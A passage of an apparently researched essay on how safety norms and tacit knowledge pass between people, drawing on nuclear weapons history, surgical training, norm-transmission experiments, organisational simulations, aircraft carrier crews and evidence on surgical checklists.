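Collective tacit knowledge is a group's sense of what is appropriate, such as how closely to follow the car in front in a particular city. According to Taber's review of the book, Collins holds that this knowledge is located in society and that individuals live off it like parasites. It changes as the group changes, so a person can keep up only by taking part. Collins thinks nobody knows how to write it down. Any rules would soon be out of date, and applying them would require the same social sense they were meant to replace.

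Most work mixes the three kinds, and people easily mistake one for another. A laboratory that assumes none of its unwritten practice can be put into words will leave out things that a patient editor could have written down. The collective part of a safety norm is probably the hardest to write down. For example, an engineer can read that serious concerns go to a manager, but learns from colleagues which concerns they regard as serious.

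### Designing a bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them later would have to repeat something like the original invention process.

A history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with physicists who thought that the hard part was over. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. They had to learn many things that physics had not prepared them for, such as how to cast high explosives without cracks or bubbles and how to make crucibles for plutonium. The growth in staff shows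 how far theory was from a working bomb, but not how much of the missing knowledge was tacit, since the staff wrote down much of what they learned.

Attempts to copy the atomic bomb are a better test. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes how the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, but their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, and Britain's also took longer than the original. Missing skills explain the British delay less well, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb and should have brought those skills home. Producing plutonium held the Soviet Union up and may explain much of Britain's delay too. Los Alamos had also divided its work into narrow tasks,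 so perhaps a few visitors could not have learned all of it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and its sister laboratory, Livermore. The designers had the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that their work still required judgement. One said that the programs explained "95 percent of physical phenomena at best" and sometimes only half. Designers thought a prediction pretty good if the measured force of an explosion came within 25 percent of it. The country had only a few dozen fully experienced designers. They had an obvious interest in calling themselves irreplaceable, but the errors in the predictions were real.

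Nobody has tested the claim about uninvention. The United States stopped full nuclear tests in 1992 but kept its laboratories open and trained a new generation there using supercomputers and small underground experiments. Senior managers still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately depends on expert judgement, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves acknowledged that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

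### What surgeons forgive

A norm may be much easier to write down than the design of a bomb, but applying it still takes judgment. A junior doctor told to "tell your senior when something goes wrong" has to decide what counts as going wrong, and whether it is wrong enough to wake someone at three in the morning. Any rule for deciding this would itself need interpreting.

The sociologist Charles Bosk studied how surgeons learn to make such decisions. He spent eighteen months in the 1970s among the residents (doctors in specialist training) at an American teaching hospital, and published the results as *Forgive and Remember* in 1979. A surgeon's essay, the Association for Academic Surgery's *Quasi-Normative Error*, lists the four types of error that Bosk found. A technical error is a failure of skill, and a judgemental error is a wrong choice of treatment. A normative error is a failure to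 do one's duties conscientiously, such as sleeping through a pager or not telling a senior about an event. A quasi-normative error breaks a particular senior surgeon's personal rule.

Senior surgeons expected beginners to make errors of technique and judgement, and forgave these errors unless the beginner kept repeating them. But Frader and Bosk write in *Mistakes, Medical* that residents who breached their duties often lost their places. Seniors could teach a clumsy beginner, but they couldn't supervise one whose reports they couldn't trust. A resident who hid a cut artery, for example, denied the senior surgeon the chance to repair it.

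Residents learned the difference by watching what happened to one another. A handbook could have listed the four types, but a resident who saw one colleague forgiven for a bad stitch and another dismissed for concealment would learn how seriously each was taken. Frader and Bosk add, following the sociologist Émile Durkheim, that public punishment reminds everyone else what the group stands for.

Quasi-normative errors show a serious weakness of learning by watching, which is that the learner sees everything the expert does but can't tell which parts matter. The surgeon who wrote the essay trained under two chest surgeons. One insisted on securing a chest tube with a silk stitch and a dry dressing, and the other on a synthetic stitch and Vaseline gauze. Each checked, and neither would accept the other's method. A resident who had worked for only one of them could easily have mistaken that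 surgeon's preference for a principle of surgery. According to Frader and Bosk, seniors punished offences against their own taste as severely as offences against universal rules, and residents found this very confusing. The laser builders who believed that electrodes needed exact machining had the same difficulty telling which details mattered.

Bosk studied one hospital half a century ago, but later work suggests that custom still influences staff more than written rules do. *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?* (Aveling, Parker and Dixon-Woods, 2015) draws on interviews with 126 people and more than 660 hours of observation in five hospitals, three in England and two in Africa. It found official standards "heavily distorted by customary practice". The African hospitals often had no written protocols, while the English ones had so many, and changed them so often,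 that staff said they couldn't keep up. This only weakly supports the prediction that people follow respected seniors over texts, because many of these staff had never read the texts in question.

### From small jobs to full membership

Bosk's residents learned norms and skills at the same time, from the same people. In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger tried to explain why the two go together. They compared studies of Mayan midwives, Liberian tailors, US Navy quartermasters, supermarket butchers and members of Alcoholics Anonymous. In their account, a newcomer starts with real but minor jobs, where the group can tolerate failure, and gradually takes on more central ones.

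The tailors' apprentices began with buttons and hems, went on to sewing, and only later cut out cloth. This reverses the order in which a tailor makes a garment. Apprentices don't risk the most expensive mistakes until they have handled enough finished trousers to know how the pieces must fit. Meanwhile, they come to see themselves as tailors, and other people come to see them that way too. Lave and Wenger think learning is mostly this change of identity. A person who wants to become a tailor has a reason to care what tailors think of him, and so adopts their standards as well as their techniques.

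Apprenticeship can fail when apprentices can't watch experienced people work. Some supermarkets put apprentice butchers at a wrapping machine in a room from which they couldn't see the experienced men cutting meat, so they learned to wrap meat rather than cut it. A junior AI researcher is in much the same position if their mentor makes the difficult safety decisions in meetings the junior doesn't attend.

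### Does it matter where a doctor trained?

In 2009, David Asch and colleagues tested whether apprenticeship has a lasting effect on a practitioner's work, which was not measured in any of this fieldwork. They used hospital records of 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007, performed by 4,124 obstetricians who had trained in 107 American residency programmes. They calculated how often the mothers suffered complications such as haemorrhage, infection or tearing, and grouped the results by the obstetrician's residency programme. The medical news site MDedge reports that they adjusted the rates for many characteristics of the patients, hospitals and physicians.

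They then sorted the programmes into fifths. Women whose obstetricians came from the worst fifth had major complications in 13.6% of deliveries, compared with 10.3% for the best fifth. The difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 3.8) is about one extra delivery with major complications in every thirty.

Sorting programmes by their results guarantees some difference between top and bottom, even if training has no effect. But chance would be unlikely to produce similar rankings on all nine measures of complications, which included infections after a caesarean and tearing in an ordinary birth. A more serious worry is that the best programmes may attract the best young doctors. Asch and colleagues adjusted for medical licensing exam scores, and the ranking barely changed. This suggests that differences in what doctors could reproduce on paper don't explain the result,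 though differences in dexterity or conscientiousness from before their training still might.

The records can't show whether what the doctors had picked up was a skill, a norm or a routine. All 107 programmes were apprenticeships, so the obstetricians in the worst fifth had also spent years working beside experienced practitioners.

### Bad habits

The main objection to relying on apprenticeship is that it passes on bad norms as well as good ones. Educators call this process the "hidden curriculum", a term Philip Jackson used in 1968 for what schools teach through their routines rather than their lessons. In 1994 Frederic Hafferty and Ronald Franks applied the term to medical ethics, arguing that students learn how doctors behave mostly outside the ethics course, from corridor talk and from seeing whom the hospital rewards.

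*Do clinical clerks suffer ethical erosion?* (Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis, 1994) reports a survey of third- and fourth-year students, who work on hospital wards, at six Pennsylvania medical schools. Of the 665 who replied, 98% had heard doctors speak of patients in derogatory terms, and 61% had seen a member of the medical team do something they thought unethical. More than half (58%) said they had done something unethical themselves, and 52% said they had misled a patient. Sixty-two percent believed they had lost at least some of their ethical principles.

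Only 36% of the students replied, and those who had done something wrong may have been more likely to reply. But even if no one else had, a fifth of the whole group had done something they thought wrong. Feudtner and colleagues also report that 80% of respondents had either acted unethically or misled a patient. By subtraction, 22% had misled a patient but reported nothing they considered unethical, which may be more worrying. Some of these deceptions were perhaps trivial or kind, but in other cases the hidden curriculum may have led students to stop seeing a problem.

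Students who had witnessed unethical behaviour had about 1.4 times the odds of having acted improperly themselves, either from fear of a poor evaluation or to fit in with the team. Misconduct may spread by example, or some students may simply be more alert to it, in others and in themselves. A single survey can't separate the two explanations. Either way, fear of the teacher's judgement and the wish to belong, which make an apprentice take correction seriously, here worked against the patient.

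In *Is the "Surgical Personality" a Threat to Patient Safety?* (2006), Bosk describes how such a habit can injure someone. He comments on an operation to place a chemotherapy tube in a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia. The surgeon had a reputation for berating anyone who offered advice. An X-ray technician and the anaesthetist both noticed that the guidewire seemed to have entered the boy's heart, but neither spoke up. The anaesthetist eventually demanded that the surgeon drain the fluid around the heart, but the surgeon closed the incision first. The boy recovered after further treatment, but he needed a second operation and his chemotherapy was delayed.

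Bosk suggests that surgeons partly inherited this manner from the military. Those he watched in the 1970s had practised in army field hospitals in Korea, and their own teachers had learned the craft in the Second World War. One of the surgeons he watched was superb at his work and a tyrant. Bosk admits that if he had followed only that man, he might have concluded that the tyranny was part of the excellence. But he had also followed colleagues who got the same results while treating people decently, a comparison that an apprentice with a single master cannot make.

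Bad norms can also be written down, as in the Japanese army's order never to be captured. But outsiders can read a written order and object to it, while it took an anonymous survey to find out what Pennsylvania's medical students were learning on the wards.

Bosk wants surgeons to keep learning from one another's stories, but he wants those stories to be about the team keeping the patient safe instead of the lone surgeon's responsibility. He points to the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where experienced crew teach newcomers through vivid stories about threats to safety, and crew of any rank can wave off a landing. He gives no figures for hospitals that have tried this, and many hospitals have since adopted written checklists as well.

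## Do unwritten norms survive turnover and rapid growth?

Bosk's surgical residents worked for years under seniors who had been at the hospital much longer. A norm is less likely to survive if the seniors leave before newcomers have learned it, or if newcomers soon outnumber the seniors. Psychologists have tested the first case on a very small scale by setting up groups and replacing their members one at a time.

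### Generations in a dark room

A still point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who estimate the distance aloud together soon settle on a shared range. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961) used this illusion, called the autokinetic effect, to test whether a false belief can persist in a group after the people who introduced it have left.

Jacobs and Campbell used groups of two to four people, one to three of whom were secretly working for the experimenters. These plants said that the light had moved 15 or 16 inches, while groups without plants put the distance at about 4 inches. After each round of judgments, one member left and a new one joined, until all the plants had gone and ordinary subjects were passing the belief on to newcomers. The exaggeration survived for several rounds after the last plant left, but it faded in every version of the experiment because each newcomer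 guessed a little lower than the people they had learned from. Starting with more plants made little clear difference, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought that the belief might last without fading in the strongest version.

MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), blamed the planted norm itself. Groups left to themselves give estimates that spread over about seven inches, so a norm one inch wide and nearly four times too high was hardly believable. They repeated the experiment with high-school students and more plausible norms, each seven inches wide. Each group had four members, three of whom were plants at the start. The plants kept their estimates between 9 and 15 inches in some groups and between 15 and 21 in others. The table shows how many of a group's estimates fell inside the planted range after all the plants had left.

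| Generation without plants | Planted norm of 9–15 inches | Planted norm of 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 91% | 63% |
| 2nd | 83% | 28% |
| 3rd | 74% | 18% |
| 4th | 72% | 5% |
| 6th | 37% | 1% |
| 8th | 27% | 2% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth generation had ever sat with a planted participant. Even so, 72% of their estimates followed the lower norm, compared with 5% for the higher one. MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups of each kind, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable, but the gap is very large.

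MacNeil and Sherif conclude that a norm lasts longer the closer it is to what newcomers would have settled on by themselves. In one of their examples, enlisted men in the US Army before the Second World War spoke to officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Old soldiers imposed this custom on the first draftees with some success, but a year into the war only a few old-timers still followed it. The army had taken in a flood of civilians, as the Meiji army did through conscription. But MacNeil and Sherif also point out that American civilians had no such forms of address and that enlisted men now had a better chance of becoming officers, so growth alone may not have ended the custom. They contrast it with English spelling, which is at least as odd and has lasted for centuries. One difference is that anyone can look up a spelling in a dictionary, while the army's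 custom depended on old soldiers.

Weick and Gilfillan (1971) compared norms that differed in how hard they were to follow. Without talking, three players each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 methods would work. The experimenters gave some groups an easy method and others a complicated one, then replaced the players one at a time for eleven generations. Groups with an easy method kept it to the end, although other methods would have been just as easy. Groups with a complicated method had switched to something easier by the fourth generation. According to MacNeil and Sherif, the experimenters taught every newcomer the group's official method, so the players who dropped it knew what it was.

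This is bad news for safety norms, which often slow people down. Skipping a check nearly always does no harm, so the check can easily look arbitrary to a newcomer who never saw the accident that led to it. But the comparison is limited, because nobody in these experiments had any reason to care about the light or the numbers. MacNeil and Sherif note that political and religious attitudes can last for generations, even when they have become harmful. An engineer who believes that a check saves lives may well keep doing it.

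Turnover can also improve a group's habits. Caldwell and Millen's *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* found that groups could build on what earlier members had learned even as the members changed. In a mathematical model from *Population turnover, behavioral conservatism, and rates of cultural evolution*, replacing experienced members with naive ones can speed up cultural change. Weick and Gilfillan's players arguably improved their game when they dropped a clumsy method, and they could see at once whether the numbers still added up. A team that drops a safety check may not find out for years whether it needed the check.

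### A job title

Unlike the groups of Jacobs and Campbell, real organisations have offices that outlast the people in them. The sociologist Lynne Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, used the same illusion but varied what subjects believed about the setting. Some believed the plant was just another person with an opinion. Zucker told others they were taking part in a model of a large organisation, where members come and go while the work continues. In a third version, the senior member also had a title, "Light Operator", and the small job of working the switch.

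The light was the same in all three versions. Newcomers adopted the exaggerated estimates more faithfully in the supposed organisation than when learning from another individual, and most faithfully when the senior member held the office of Light Operator. People who had learned from the Light Operator also stayed closer to the exaggeration when they later judged alone, and were harder to talk out of it. In a later review, Zucker (1987) describes institutionalised conduct as rule-like and "not tied to particular actors or situations".

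Jacobs and Campbell had done little to make the norm last by adding more confederates, while Zucker made it last longer with a few sentences and a job title. Newcomers probably saw the estimates as part of the job, and so as something others would expect of them. This complicates the prediction that people follow the deeds of respected seniors, because the Light Operator had done nothing to earn respect, yet the title gave authority to a wrong answer.

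### A simulated firm

Zucker's organisation existed only in her instructions, and it never grew or chose its members. In *Keeping the Faith* (1991), J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll simulated a firm that did both. Each employee has a score for how fully they have absorbed the firm's culture, and the program simulates hiring, socialisation and departures in every period.

The firm first hires enough people to replace those who left and to meet its growth target. The more selective the firm is set to be, the higher its recruits' scores and the less they vary. Management training then raises everyone's score, colleagues pull it towards the firm's average, and some of it decays. Finally, some employees leave, either for reasons unrelated to culture, such as a better job, or because they don't fit in. Those who don't fit in have low scores, so the average rises when they leave.

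Takahashi (髙橋, 2021), in *組織文化の組織内浸透に影響を与える要因* (roughly, "Factors that affect how organisational culture spreads within an organisation"), summarises findings that selective hiring and training by management strengthened the culture, as one would expect. But turnover made hardly any difference, and the culture of a fast-growing firm settled at a high level.

In the 1991 simulation, as Takahashi describes it, a firm can grow at any speed without becoming less selective. Takahashi thought this unrealistic and rebuilt the simulation with individual recruiters, who talk to each applicant three times before deciding. The faster the firm is growing, the more readily they accept applicants with low scores. Growth weakened the culture in this version, which Takahashi admits is obvious from the way the model is set up. The two simulations therefore differ more in how they treat hiring than in how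 they treat growth, and a real firm could find out which one it resembles by checking whether its hiring standards slipped as it expanded.

More surprisingly, Takahashi found that each increase in the exit rate made the culture stronger, because misfits left and the recruiters replaced them with people they had already begun to win over. Carroll and Harrison, in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, also found that rising turnover strengthened the network of influence when people's influence on one another depended on when they had joined.

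But when two of Takahashi's employees meet, the one with the lower score moves towards the other, and the one with the higher score never moves down. Takahashi defends this by arguing that a weak colleague may just as well spur a strong one on. Even so, the assumption means that a newcomer can never teach a veteran to cut corners, which is one of the main risks in a firm full of newcomers.

Harrison and Carroll later applied their model to mergers. LaPlante (2006), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the strongest effects came from selective hiring, management's training and "alienation", their term for the extent to which employees who don't fit in leave voluntarily. Managers or colleagues might prompt them to leave by ignoring them or giving them unpleasant work. Carroll told her that managers should treat the finding with caution because it depends on the assumptions of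 a theoretical model.

Managers also have a safety reason for caution, because these simulations measure how strongly people hold a culture, whatever it contains. In a firm that has become careless, the employee who doesn't fit in may be the one who keeps objecting, and the culture will get stronger when that person leaves.

### Dilution in numbers

A much simpler model, with invented numbers, illustrates how hiring can dilute a norm. Imagine a firm of 100 people who all hold some norm, such as reporting their own mistakes promptly. Ten leave during the year, and colleagues succeed in teaching the norm to 80% of new hires. If the firm stays the same size, it hires ten people, eight of whom take up the norm, and ends the year with 98 holders out of 100. If it doubles in size, it hires 110 people, 88 of whom take up the norm, and ends the year with 178 holders out of 200, or 89%.

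In the second year, some newcomers to the doubling firm will learn from colleagues who don't hold the norm themselves. Suppose the chance of picking it up falls in proportion, to 80% of 89%, or about 71%. Let s be the share of staff who hold the norm, d the fraction who leave each year, g the yearly growth rate and c the fidelity of teaching (the chance that a newcomer learns the norm from a colleague who holds it). Then:

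next year's share = s × [(1 − d) + (g + d) × c] / (1 + g)

The first term in the square brackets is the holders who stay, and the second is the newcomers who learn from them. Dividing by 1 + g adjusts for the firm's new size. With c = 0.8 and d = 0.1, the share falls from 100% to about 90% over five years if the firm doesn't grow, and to about 56% if it doubles every year.

Growth weakens the norm here only by raising the share of staff who are new. At the end of each year, newcomers make up 10% of the static firm and 55% of the doubling one. A firm that never grew but replaced 55% of its staff every year would lose the norm at the same rate as the doubling firm.

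The next table shows the share after five years under some other assumptions.

| Assumption | No growth | Staff doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 56% |
| 30% of recruits already hold the norm | 94% | 76% |
| Teaching works 95% of the time | 98% | 87% |
| Teaching works 60% of the time | 82% | 29% |

Selective hiring limits how far the norm declines, as well as how fast. If 30% of recruits always arrive with the norm and the rest learn it as before, the share of staff who hold it never falls below about 68%, however fast the firm grows. Faster growth only makes the share reach that level sooner. Such recruits are hard to find, though, and a firm that needs 110 of them this year and 220 the next will probably find it harder each time.

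A good text could make colleagues better teachers by reminding them what to cover, which is the case in the third row, or it could reach newcomers whose colleagues have taught them nothing. If it reached 30% of those newcomers, the arithmetic would be the same as for selective hiring, and the share would again stop falling at about 68%. Hiring doesn't dilute a text, because the four-hundredth employee can read the same words as the fortieth. But newcomers can learn only some parts of a norm by reading, and Collins's laser builders found that reading can teach very little.

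The fourth row may be the most realistic for a firm that doubles. In the static firm, nine established employees can teach each newcomer. In the doubling firm, 90 established employees have to teach 110 newcomers while also doing their own work, so teaching would probably get worse. The teachers are inexperienced too. After two years of doubling, 81 of the original 100 people remain in a firm of 400, so only about 20% of the staff have been there for two years, compared with 81% without growth.

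The effect of turnover also depends on who leaves. Suppose 80% of the staff at a firm that isn't growing hold the norm. If the ten people who leave in a year all don't hold it, the share rises to about 86%, which is how turnover helps in Takahashi's simulation. If all ten hold it, perhaps because they are tired of being the only ones who report their mistakes, the share falls to about 76%.

The model is too pessimistic in giving each newcomer only one chance to learn. Real colleagues can correct someone in their second year, and a whole firm can learn at once from one frightening accident. The model is also too optimistic in assuming that nobody who has learned the norm ever drops it. No one knows the value of c for a real safety norm.

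### Ships that replace their crews

An aircraft carrier seems a difficult place to maintain unwritten norms. Its crew, many of them barely out of their teens, launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) puts turnover at nearly 100% every forty months or so, about 30% a year, which leaves hardly anyone aboard who was there four years earlier. In the model above, with 80% fidelity and no other help, that turnover would reduce a norm from 100% to about 73% in five years, yet the carriers in the study kept operating safely year after year.

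Part of the explanation is that most people who join a carrier's crew already have experience of carriers. Rochlin and colleagues give most weight to the senior chief petty officers, enlisted specialists with long service who move among similar ships. Many officers have also served on other carriers in other jobs. In the model's terms, many of the recruits already hold the norm because the ship draws them from a much larger navy, where they learned it.

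The crew also changes gradually, even during a deployment, so there are always people aboard who know the ship. Rochlin and colleagues describe the ship as one huge school, in which everyone except the most junior is both a teacher and a trainee. A typical lieutenant commander is trying to master the present job while training subordinates and learning about the next job. The researchers came to think that rotation helped, because constant retraining kept people from becoming complacent. But they also saw that some officers became good at a task and never did it again, and that good ideas left the ship before anyone could build on them.

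The navy's manuals describe individual tasks in detail, and its standard operating procedures describe how to fit the tasks together. But as Rochlin and colleagues point out, operations are so complex that nobody "can know the content and sequence of every task". No manual explains how to make the whole operation run smoothly, and the crew learn that from one another during exercises and deployments. The researchers were struck by how many rules, formal and informal, the crew took for granted and seldom put into words.

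The researchers expected a ship run by the book, with constant formal orders and salutes, and were surprised by how flexible even the chain of command was from day to day. Junior sailors can wave off a landing, a power Bosk admired. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often praise one in public for being right.

This is good evidence that a demanding practice can survive heavy turnover, but weaker evidence of why it does. The Berkeley group chose to study dangerous organisations that had few accidents, so they had no unreliable carrier for comparison. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the subject, also warns that flight operations may not be typical of the rest of the ship, let alone of the navy.

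The navy became much safer despite turnover. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But these totals aren't adjusted for how much the navy flew, and its aircraft, decks, training and written procedures all changed between those years. The totals therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from what sailors taught one another.

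Continuity can also preserve practices that nobody needs. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about an artillery drill with a step that no one could explain, until a veteran of the First World War watched it and said, "Well, of course, he's holding the horses." The book's source is Jan Harold Brunvand, a folklorist best known for collecting urban legends, so the story may not be true, though similar things surely happen.

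A carrier is also a poor model for a company that doubles every year. Its crew stays about the same size, and the navy can send it chiefs who have spent fifteen years on other carriers. A young company in a new industry has no similar pool of experienced people to draw on. A better comparison might be a carrier that has just left the shipyard, whose crew haven't yet worked together at sea. One of the researchers observed such a ship and found the effects of the missing continuity obvious and dramatic.

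### When the work stops

Economists can estimate how quickly an organisation loses experience by studying factories. Workers usually need fewer hours per ship or aircraft as they build more of them. If that experience lasted for ever, a pause in production wouldn't affect the hours needed, so economists look at what happens when production slows down.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. They estimated that a yard that stopped building would have only about 3% of its knowledge left after a year. This is hard to believe, and Peter Thompson (2007), using better data on the shipyards, found much slower forgetting, at roughly 4 to 6% a month. At that rate, a yard would still have between about half and three-fifths of its knowledge after a year. Argote and her colleagues also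 checked whether yards with more hiring and departures did worse, and found no clear effect. One possible reason is that the yards had divided the work into simple, standard jobs that a newcomer could learn quickly.

C. Lanier Benkard (2000) found a similar rate for a much more complicated product, the Lockheed TriStar airliner. He estimated that Lockheed lost about 39% of its experience each year. When the company cut production in the 1970s, it began to need more labour per aircraft, although its workers should have been getting faster. Benkard thought turnover was an important cause of the loss, since Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell, and seniority rules moved many of those who stayed into jobs they didn't know.

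These studies measured hours of labour, so applying their findings to norms takes some guesswork. A riveter who comes back after a year may be slow but still refuse to pass a bad joint. Norms could also fade sooner than skill, because slow work shows up in the accounts within weeks, while a yard may not find out that its people have stopped caring about bad joints until a ship cracks.

In the best-known case of forgetting, turnover coincided with a long break in production. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for American submarine missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989. When the government decided about a decade later to refurbish the warheads, it could no longer make it. In a 2009 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the plant had kept few records of the process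 and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The problems delayed the refurbishment by about a year and cost roughly $70 million.

A 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* complicates the GAO's suggestion that better records would have solved the problem. Engineers eventually reconstructed the old process from the available records, but the result still wasn't right, because the modern process removed an impurity that had been in the original raw material and that the final product needed. The original workers didn't know this, and didn't need to as long as they kept using the same supplies in the same way, so they couldn't have written it down or told their successors.

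## Do written rules make dangerous work safer?

Written records remain after the people who made them leave. The records at Oak Ridge weren't enough for engineers to make Fogbank again, but without any records they would have had to reinvent it.

### The case for a text

A firm can use written rules to teach newcomers, however fast it hires them. Outsiders can also check the firm's conduct against those rules, as readers of an AI developer's safety framework can.

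Experts also need reminding to do things they already know work. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues studied eight hospitals for *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009). All eight had antibiotics for preventing infection, but before the checklist was introduced, patients who needed them got them at the right time in only 56% of operations. Part of the problem was that some hospitals gave the antibiotics on the ward, where delays were common.

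The best argument for writing rules down is that they make it easier for junior staff to challenge senior staff. During the operation on the boy with leukaemia that Bosk described, an X-ray technician saw that something was wrong but kept quiet, because speaking up would have meant challenging the surgeon's judgement with his or her own. With a written rule, a junior need only ask whether the senior has followed it. Nitobe's samurai had no written rules, so one who disagreed could only try persuasion or shed his own blood.

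Intensive care units in Michigan began trying written rules in 2004. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, had reduced the guidance on putting a catheter into a large vein to five steps, such as washing hands and using sterile drapes. Nurses were allowed to stop a doctor who skipped a step. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reports that the average infection rate across about a hundred units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within eighteen months.

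Three years later, Bosk, Pronovost and two colleagues published *Reality Check for Checklists*, which warned against crediting the checklist alone. The Michigan units also had local leaders, regular infection figures and managers who backed the nurses. Any hospital can use a checklist, but whether a doctor stops when a nurse points out a missed step may depend on what happened to the last nurse who spoke up.

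### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has been tested on a much larger scale, with more confusing results. In the 2009 version, a team goes through 19 items aloud at three moments: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items confirm a fact, such as the patient's identity or the number of sponges. Others get people talking to each other, as when everyone gives their name and role or the surgeon describes what might go wrong.

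Haynes and colleagues compared operations before and after eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, adopted the checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues made the same comparison for 101 hospitals that the province had required to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

| | Eight cities (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
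|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Source of the figures | A trained data collector at each hospital | Routine health records |
| How the list arrived | Pilot project with a local leader, training and visits | Left largely to each hospital |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The study was large enough that its confidence intervals exclude anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight cities, though they include falls of up to about 20% in the odds of death and 10% in the odds of a complication.

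The hospitals' locations may explain part of the difference. In the four richer cities of the 2009 study, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. But complications still fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in those cities, and one of the four hospitals was in Toronto.

Both studies compared results before and after the change without a control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. In the 2009 study, Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures. Staff at one hospital carried out all six in 94% of operations both before and after they began using the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings, which weren't among the six measures, may have helped. Or staff may have been more careful because they knew they were in a study, which Haynes and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't rule out.

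In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape explained the result more bluntly. He thought Ontario's hospitals had probably not really used the checklist, although they reported using it in nearly every operation. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) supports this with interviews from 2011. Most of the 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists interviewed across Canada said that teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. Some hospitals had announced the list in a memo, and one surgeon said, "We don't know how to do it, we're not trained". Urbach was one of the researchers, so he was not ignoring this problem. Only 22 of the 607 doctors invited gave an interview, so people with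 complaints may be over-represented.

Leape's explanation is plausible but a little too convenient, because defenders of any rule that doesn't help patients can say the staff didn't follow it properly. Some attempts have also failed even though staff were well supported. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American one in which staff had team training, monitoring and coaching. Deaths went from 0.9% to 1%, although infections after bowel surgery fell by half.

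Better-designed studies favour the checklist, with reservations. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced it to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, with lectures for the staff. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, a drop of 8.4 percentage points. The second figure excludes the quarter of later operations in which staff skipped some or all of the list, but the drop is still 7.5 points when they are included. The overall fall in deaths, from 1.6% to 1.0%, was not statistically significant. Surgeons and ward doctors recorded the complications themselves and almost certainly knew that the checklist had been introduced, though nobody had told them which results the researchers would measure.

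South Carolina invited all its hospitals to join a voluntary twelve-step programme for using surgical checklists. Decisions in Dentistry's *Study Finds Surgical Checklists Improve Care* (2017) reports that deaths after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the 14 hospitals that took part and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% in 44 others. Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* puts the reduction at 22%. The raw fall is 16%, and the 22% figure seems to come from comparing it with the rise in the other hospitals. Hospitals that finish such a programme are probably better run than those that don't, so the checklist may explain only part of the fall. Atul Gawande, who worked on both this project and the 2009 study, told Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists won't save lives if teams "treat them as just ticking a box".

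Researchers have continued to disagree about the WHO surgical safety checklist. In a BMJ debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Haynes and Gawande defended the list, while Urbach and Dimick were unconvinced. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three analyses that pool earlier studies. All three put the reduction in deaths at roughly a quarter, but González Mariño rated confidence in them "critically low", mostly because of weaknesses in their methods. A larger review, *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), covers 300 studies, of which only 38% describe how teams went through the list. In that 38%, the benefit to communication and safety culture was clearer than the benefit to patients.

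The checklist probably helps when a team stops and goes through it together, but requiring hospitals to report that they use it seems to add very little. Researchers could test this properly if they recorded what teams did as well as what they ticked.

### Work as written and work as done

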